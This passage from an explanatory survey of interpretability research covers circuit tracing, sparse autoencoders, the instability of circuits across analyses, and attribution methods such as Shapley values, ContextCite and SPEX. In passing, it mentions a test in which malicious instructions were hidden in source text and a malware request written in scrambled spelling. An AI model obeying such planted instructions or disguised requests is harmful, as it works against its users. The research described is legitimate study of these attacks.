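They tested this by weakening the main component's signal by degrees. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal, they found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

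E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. The component then contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal disappears. It follows the same rule in both cases, although it looks like a dormant backup.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which makes them counterweights. They tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions don't apply to the whole network. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task were also counterweights.

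Under this account, it may be possible to find backups without removing anything. Gong and colleagues proved that if a backup is perfectly dormant, no score based on that component alone in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant one. But the proof doesn't cover scores based on how two components connect. Ahmad and colleagues found that the alignment between the main component's weights and a later component's correlated at 0.73 with the strength of the compensation.

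A model's components may also compensate for one another during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token, even when nothing has been removed from the model. A component's immediate output can therefore be a poor guide to its final effect.

### Separating the features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition by giving each feature its own place in a much longer list. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. In its basic form, it turns a model's internal state x into a long list f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

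f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Cf

Training adjusts A, b and C to reduce both the error |x − x̂|² and a penalty that grows with the values in f. The penalty keeps almost all entries of f at zero. A researcher then looks at the texts that make one entry of f largest and labels the feature, for example as "French text".

Labels on features can make a model seem better explained than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10 percent of its training computation.

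Using more features reduces the error but can also split one useful concept into many narrow features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, so their analysis had no one feature for "the model is about to write 'during'". Retraining the autoencoder can also produce a different set of features.

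### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, goes further and shows how features lead to an output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in five steps.

1. They replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the blocks' calculations. For Haiku it had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
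2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and normalisation factors. These stay fixed, so the effects of features on one another simply add up.
3. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The output now matches the original exactly for this prompt.
4. They draw an arrow between two nodes wherever one affects the other directly. The arrow's strength is the first node's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.
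5. They remove the least influential nodes, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

The exact match in step 3 is no evidence that the graph is right, since the error nodes guarantee it. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 percent. For a smaller 18-layer model it was 11.5 percent, yet when that model ran with the transcoder and no error nodes, it chose the same next token only half the time. (The test used prompts on which the original model was right but not very confident.)

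The graphs are also large, and a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means no influence from error nodes or discarded parts. Cutting the graph to 27 nodes, few enough for a person to understand, reduced the score to 0.58.

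In the best cases, the graphs show something that the output alone wouldn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as one directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

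Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One cause of failure was that attention was held fixed. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had identified B as the correct answer but not how. Another graph failed on a request for malware in scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

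Anthropic has since extended the graphs to include the features that steer attention, and other researchers have adapted them for image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) used graphs to find the features that give an object its usual colour. Changing these features altered the colour more successfully than changing features chosen by a simpler method, but in one model it still destroyed a third of the objects. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of grouping features, though it tested only one model on a limited set of tasks.

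### Taking the parameters apart

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activity but don't explain its parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, split up the parameters themselves. Their method, VPD, writes each table of weights as a sum of the simplest possible tables. Each of these responds to one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output.

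A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces, in whole or in part, must not change the output much. To enforce this, the training program searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. VPD therefore can't label both A and B unnecessary just because each can be removed alone, since the search would remove them together.

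The researchers tested VPD on a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, were needed for any one token. With up to eight times as many pieces available, VPD still used about the same number, so it didn't split concepts the way transcoders did. The researchers could also rewrite by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

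But the pieces don't fully reproduce the model. With only the needed pieces switched on, it performed like a version that had received 8 to 12 percent of the original training computation. When random amounts of the other pieces remained, the figure was 27 percent. A longer search still found combinations that broke the model completely. Llama 3.1 405B has 6,000 times as many parameters as this test model. Even 205 pieces form 20,910 pairs.

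Another method works on much larger models but explains less about the calculation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an internal state in ordinary English and the other to rebuild the state from that description. For the models they studied, including Claude Opus 4.6, the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

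The descriptions helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they sometimes mention details that were not in the prompt. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. In one check, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then changed the model's state to match. The rhyme changed about half the time. The method can suggest what information a state contains, but not which calculations produced it.

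### Is size the obstacle?

Some evidence suggests that larger models are harder to analyse. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, but almost twice the error. Looking for circuits also takes more computation in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods need a separate experiment for each possible connection. Faster approximations exist, but some forms of the search are provably hard.

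Larger models may also have more backups. Induction heads help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. After a text mentions "Aunt Sally", for example, they help it predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five of these heads from each model it tested, the models lost between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of this ability. The two smallest losses were in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, which were among the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the study found a group of heads whose removal destroyed 97.1 percent of the ability, but the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

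Other behaviours are far more compact, even in models with billions of parameters. In the true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of the other three models, carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. The researchers measured this by giving those neurons the values they would have had for the opposite statement. The result shows where much of the verdict passes through, but doesn't explain how the model determines whether the statement is true.

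Models built to be understood provide the best evidence that size alone is not the obstacle. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

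The researchers tested 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
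- Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new failure is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples used to find it.

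Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved their ability to predict code and made their circuits smaller. This suggests that size alone does not make a model hard to explain.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most advanced models. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and each circuit they studied by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models have a meaning of their own, which is not true of ordinary models. Training a sparse model doesn't make an existing chatbot easier to explain.

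### What a parameter count measures

The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs and, in models that use every parameter for every token, roughly how much arithmetic each token requires. It also limits how long an exact description of the model needs to be. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, can be described exactly in little more than 810 gigabytes, the size of its parameters at 16 bits each.

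It may be possible to describe a model with fewer numbers than it has parameters. For example, a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million parameters, but if every row is a multiple of the same list, 2,000 numbers are enough to describe it. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in how much there is to explain. The count also doesn't measure how many features a model stores, how many components contribute to one answer, or how many of those components have backups.

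A good explanation of a model can be as long as the model itself. The 10,000 or so pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they replace. The pieces are easier to study than the weights because a researcher can ignore 98 percent of the pieces for any one token.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Some of the difficulty would then come from what a model has learned. If it has memorised a million unrelated facts, a complete explanation has to include all of them, however few parameters store them.

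## Do two analyses of the same model find the same explanation?

Two people who study the same model can find different circuits or different features, and both results can pass the usual tests. Researchers still often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if each model had exactly one.

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value. For example, if all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither is identifiable. If we also know that the first is 4 larger than the second, they must be 7 and 3, so both are identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard.

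### Two circuits for one function

The logic function XOR ("exclusive or") turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One circuit for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", and turns on when the first result is on and the second is off. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", and turns on when either result is on.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output of either circuit |
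|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the circuits' internal parts reveals a difference that their inputs and outputs don't show. With both inputs on, switching off "A and B" in the first circuit turns the output on. In the second circuit, both internal parts are already off, so switching them off changes nothing.

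The parts of a neural network have no labels, so a researcher has to decide which neurons make up a part and which of their values count as "on". Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit within it on its own. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each of these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

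They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. A match passed if changing those neurons had the same effect on the network's output as changing the corresponding step had on the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These counts are high partly because the same logic counts as a separate explanation each time it is found in different neurons. But the two algorithms are conflicting accounts of what the network is computing, and the test could not rule out either.

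When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Large language models are far bigger than these networks but also do far more, so the experiments don't show how many explanations would fit such a model.

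### The same model with a different seed

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal state into a long list of features, and its training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the seed for those weights.

They paired each feature in one autoencoder with the most similar available feature in the other. A feature counted as shared if two measures of similarity gave the same partner and both gave a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). The autoencoders for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared only 30 percent of them. Those for the much smaller Pythia-160M had about 33,000 each and shared 42 percent. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical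 one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the citation feature.

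Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Is a stable core enough?

One reply is that recurring features may be the ones that matter. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but GPT-2 is a small model and these autoencoders had only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

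Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. As a group, they covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, but each run divided that region into different features.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes a stronger case for a stable core. It assumes that each internal state is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It proves that under these conditions any shorter list that describes the states exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. For example, a list with a feature for "tree beside a sidewalk" but none for "tree" would have to combine that feature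 with another for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree in a field.

One theory predicts that small autoencoders find the most common features and that larger ones keep these while adding rarer ones. In autoencoders with about 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had a match in every larger size tested, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. These tests used two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

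The theory fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as autoencoders grow, since a larger autoencoder has more room for rare features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where they tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth found 43 percent. All four reconstructed the data about equally well.

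A stable core may therefore be enough to describe what a model usually does. It is less reassuring for a safety team looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, because a rarely active feature contributes little to average reconstruction and is easy to miss.

Good performance doesn't guarantee matching features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens had nearly the same reconstruction quality as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

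### Circuits that change with the data

Circuits vary too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

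That was also the average overlap when the researchers resampled the test examples at random, leaving some out and repeating others. Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On one task, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was 0.086.

Analyses can disagree partly because a connection's importance varies from one example to the next. Even when the researchers calculated it exactly, its standard deviation was often about half its average. The faster approximations that most studies use varied more. But this variation doesn't prove that the explanation is unidentifiable, because more data or a better method might reduce it. In the XOR network, by contrast, the researchers had listed every circuit, and many still fitted perfectly.

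Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuit behind each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matched singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over all the sentences would give one circuit for what may be two mechanisms. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers every wording of a task, because the possible wordings are countless.

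### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two different circuits might still be equivalent. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models and a copying task. After seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits, some using common tokens and others using rarer ones.

The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between runs with common and rare tokens also showed that the model used those states interchangeably. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

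*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis and reached a less comforting result. Mahale wanted to know whether a company could use circuits to document an AI system under the European Union's AI Act, and tested 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software, on GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task. Fewer than half produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

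Two randomly chosen statements disagreed 73 percent of the time. About 48 percent of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44 percent mainly in the late ones. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The method therefore did better than random selection, but not well enough to establish where the behaviour was located.

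These two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method, including the measure of success. Each measure captures a slightly different property of the model, so some disagreement is expected. GPT-2 small also has backup components for this task, so different methods may select different components. Mahale's result covers only one small model and one task.

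### What a random network can "explain"

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs similar checks. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, a similar explanation of a trained network is weak evidence of how that network works.

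Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature and predicted from the description which tokens would activate it. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

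The descriptions of the random networks weren't false, because a random network still turns different words into different internal states, and an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one particular word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed simple. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, so it is little evidence of whether the feature is part of a learned calculation.

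Korznikov and colleagues randomised autoencoders instead of the model. They held some parts of each autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The two kinds did equally well when the researchers used features to edit the model's output.

Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for features that each depend on only a few features from the previous step. These sparse connections were always much more common in trained networks than in random ones.

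### Predicting the effect of a change

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes this idea by defining an algorithm as an explanation of a network if the two respond the same way to corresponding changes. A common test runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run to the other. If that part stands for "A and B", the output should change exactly as it would if someone changed "A and B" in the algorithm.

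This test is stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, but its result depends on how researchers translate between the network's numbers and the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100 percent on this test for the Mary and John task, so the match came from the translation rather than from anything the models had learned. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but could miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way.

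*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating in advance which questions about changes to the model an explanation should answer, then measuring how often it answers them correctly. By this standard, two explanations that always give the same answers are equally good for answering those questions. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same motion.

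If two explanations imply different effects from the same change to a model, researchers can make the change and see which effect occurs. The most useful tests involve changes or inputs that researchers didn't use to find the explanation. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would make a model miscount brackets. Passing such a test doesn't rule out explanations that nobody has thought of.

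### Steadier methods

Several recent methods make results more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many autoencoders and built a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) limited how independently the two halves of an autoencoder could vary, and found that features then matched better across random seeds in Gemma 2 2B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrained the autoencoder's weights for the same purpose.

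For circuits, Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method that is at least as stable as the leading one when the examples change, but different sentence patterns still produce different circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report consistency. Using an autoencoder that allows a fixed number of active features, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features from different runs. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, which is the share of pairs above a threshold.

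Consistent results can also be misleading, because fixing the seed makes every run produce the same features whether or not they are the right ones. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for all the autoencoders in a public collection for its Gemma 2 models. They suspect that this contributed to an earlier study's finding of matching features in neighbouring layers.

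As of late 2026, researchers have no agreed standard for how stable an explanation must be. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests an average overlap of at least 0.8 when the examples are resampled, above the 0.56 it measured. Mahale proposes that a company file an explanation only if at least 80 percent of reasonable analyses lead to the same statement. In Mahale's study, the most common statement accounted for 41 percent.

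## Why is a page of text or an image harder to explain than a yes-or-no decision?

A spam filter's answer is either "spam" or "not spam", so explaining it can only mean explaining why the filter chose one label over the other. People can ask far more questions about a page of text or an image. This difficulty comes from the output, so it would remain even if the model were small and every analysis of its workings agreed.

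One way to compare outputs is to count the bits they carry. An output chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6.

| Output | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 1 bit |
| One of 1,000 categories | about 10 bits |
| 500-token answer, vocabulary of 100,000 | about 8,300 bits |
| Uncompressed colour image, 1024 by 1024 | about 25 million bits |

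The figure for the image allows 8 bits for each of three colours at each of 1,048,576 points.

### Why the raw count is too high

These maximums treat every token or colour as equally likely, but most sequences of tokens are gibberish that a model would almost never write. The surprisal of an answer takes the model's own probabilities into account:

surprisal = −log₂ P(answer)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. A text's surprisal is close to the smallest size to which a program can compress it using those probabilities. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), a method called arithmetic coding comes within about two bits of that surprisal.

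The branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, gives a rough idea of the difference between a page of text and a yes-or-no decision. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that, in one case, the factor at the start of the output was 12 for a raw model but only 1.2 for the chatbot version. If those values held throughout a 500-token answer, its total surprisal would average about 1,800 bits for the raw model and 130 for the chatbot. The factor usually falls as the text goes on, so the real figures could be lower.

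The seed also limits how many different images a generator can make. With a 64-bit seed, one prompt and fixed settings, it can make at most 2⁶⁴, so 64 bits are enough to specify which one it made.

Neither count equals the number of decisions a person would want explained. Suppose a chatbot writes "Do not take this with alcohol", and "not" had a probability of 0.99. That word has almost no surprisal, but it is the most important word in the sentence. If the chatbot had opened its answer with "Sure" when "Certainly" was equally likely, that choice would have a full bit of surprisal, but hardly anyone would ask about it.

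Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how few bits can carry the useful part of an answer. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku attempted a problem and generated ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The larger Claude Opus answered them, using ten bits in total, and Haiku then revised its solution. By comparison, a full Opus answer to a problem from the AIME mathematics competition averaged 1,083 tokens, or up to 18,000 bits.

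On problems that Haiku got wrong but a larger model got right, this corrected 23 to 72 percent of the answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But Haiku often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On school mathematics problems it corrected 19 percent of its wrong answers alone and 23 percent with Opus's help, and on the AIME problems it did slightly better alone. Much of the gain therefore came from further work by Haiku, not from the ten bits. The number of bits someone needs depends on what they can already work out, and so does the amount of explanation a reader needs.

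### Where the combinations come from

Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question using 20 passages from different documents. A full account of how the passages affected the answer would have to cover every combination of them, because passages can interact. Each passage is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

A yes-or-no classifier that read the same 20 passages would have just as many subsets, but its output has only one property, the label, with one alternative. The chatbot's answer has a tone, a length, a recommendation, a level of confidence and many other properties, each with several alternatives. "Why did it recommend surgery?" could mean why surgery instead of medication, waiting, or no recommendation at all, and different passages might explain each contrast. With ten properties and three alternatives for each, the million subsets become about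 31 million possible comparisons.

Randomness adds to the computation, because a chatbot has to answer several times for each subset, while a classifier typically gives the probability of its label in a single run. Even ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot recommends surgery. If the true rate is 50 percent, anywhere from three to seven of the ten answers will commonly recommend it.

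### A fair share for each passage

The best-known way to divide the credit among inputs is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the winnings of a game among its players. Let v(S) be the quantity to explain when the model receives only the passages in subset S, such as the chance that it recommends surgery. With n passages, the Shapley value of passage i is

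φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the passages in S come before i when someone adds the passages one by one in random order. The second bracket is the difference that adding i to S makes. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference passage i makes over all possible orders.

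For example, passage A might say that a bridge closes when the wind exceeds 80 kilometres an hour, and passage B that today's wind is 95. A chatbot given neither passage has a 10 percent chance of saying the bridge is closed. The chance is 20 percent with A alone, 30 percent with B alone and 90 percent with both. If A comes first, it adds 10 points and B then adds 70. If B comes first, it adds 20 and A then adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 35 points and B adds 45, which add up to the total rise of 80.

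Those shares are fair, but they leave out the most useful fact, that neither passage adds much without the other. Separately, they add 10 and 20 points. Using both adds another 50, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

With 20 passages, the formula needs v(S) for all 1,048,576 subsets. Estimating each value from ten generated answers takes 10,485,760 generations, or about four months at one per second. With 100 passages, the number of subsets has 31 digits. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random selection of orders, but they still need many runs for a precise result.

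### Finding the passages behind a statement

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by assuming that only a few passages matter and that their effects can be added together. It keeps the model's original statement and calculates how probable that statement would have been with parts of the source text missing. This takes one scoring run per version of the text, without generating new answers.

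The method repeatedly deletes a random selection of about half the sentences and records the probability p of the original statement each time. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a formula that adds up the effects of individual sentences. It then fits this formula using LASSO, a technique that sets the weights of most sentences to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

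In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the result. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the additive formula worked well.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat alternatives such as removing one sentence at a time or measuring how strongly the model's attention layers drew on each sentence. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the source text, and the method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part more than 95 percent of the time.

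Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the passage that caused a statement from a passage that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may be no passage that supports the claim, but their method can still find the sentence the model misread. The citations a chatbot adds to its answer are usually meant only to identify supporting passages.

The additive formula fails when one passage's effect depends on another. In the bridge example, adding the separate effects of A and B on the log-odds scale predicts a 49 percent chance of "closed" with both passages, but the true figure is 90 percent.

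### Finding groups of words that act together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what is missed when each word is scored separately. The sentence is praise, but hiding "never" turns it into criticism. Scoring single words gives both "never" and "fails" positive values, though the praise comes from the two words together. Earlier methods that score groups of words check every group up to a given size, so they can handle only about 20 inputs.

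SPEX handles about 1,000. It describes the output as a sum of contributions from groups:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m records which inputs a mask keeps and which it hides, k is a group of inputs, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of inputs in k that the mask keeps. The group's weight F(k) is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. There are 2ⁿ groups, but SPEX assumes that only a few have weights far from zero.

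It finds those few using ideas from error-correcting codes, which let a phone recover a message from a noisy signal. Each set of masks combines the weights of many groups into a few totals. Because large weights are rare, a total usually contains at most one large weight. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that weight in a pattern that depends on its group, so the signs can be used to identify the group.

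Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting formula predicted a model's output when they masked inputs at random. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20 percent better than those from separate scores. For one question that came with 128 sentences of source text, the highest-ranked group of three sentences matched the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

They also used SPEX to investigate an error. GPT-4o mini received a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It chose the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found that both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards that answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle.

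SPEX still takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, although those inputs can form about 79 million groups of up to five. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. In their tests, when one member is removed from one of the strongest groups, the remaining group is also among the strongest more than 80 percent of the time. They train small decision trees, which pick up this structure easily, to predict the model's response to masked inputs, and then identify the important groups from the trees.

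On four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15 to 25 percent better than predictions from separate scores. ProxySPEX does worse if the important groups don't contain smaller important ones, and SPEX can fail if many groups matter. In two of the tests, the formula needed about 200 terms to stay accurate. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to read than single scores.

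Both methods need f to be a single number. For a written answer, they use the probability of the original wording, as *ContextCite* does. This saves much computation but measures only how likely the model is to repeat the same words. If deleting a passage made the model give the same advice in a different style, the probability would fall as though the advice had changed.

### Choosing one property and changing the prompt

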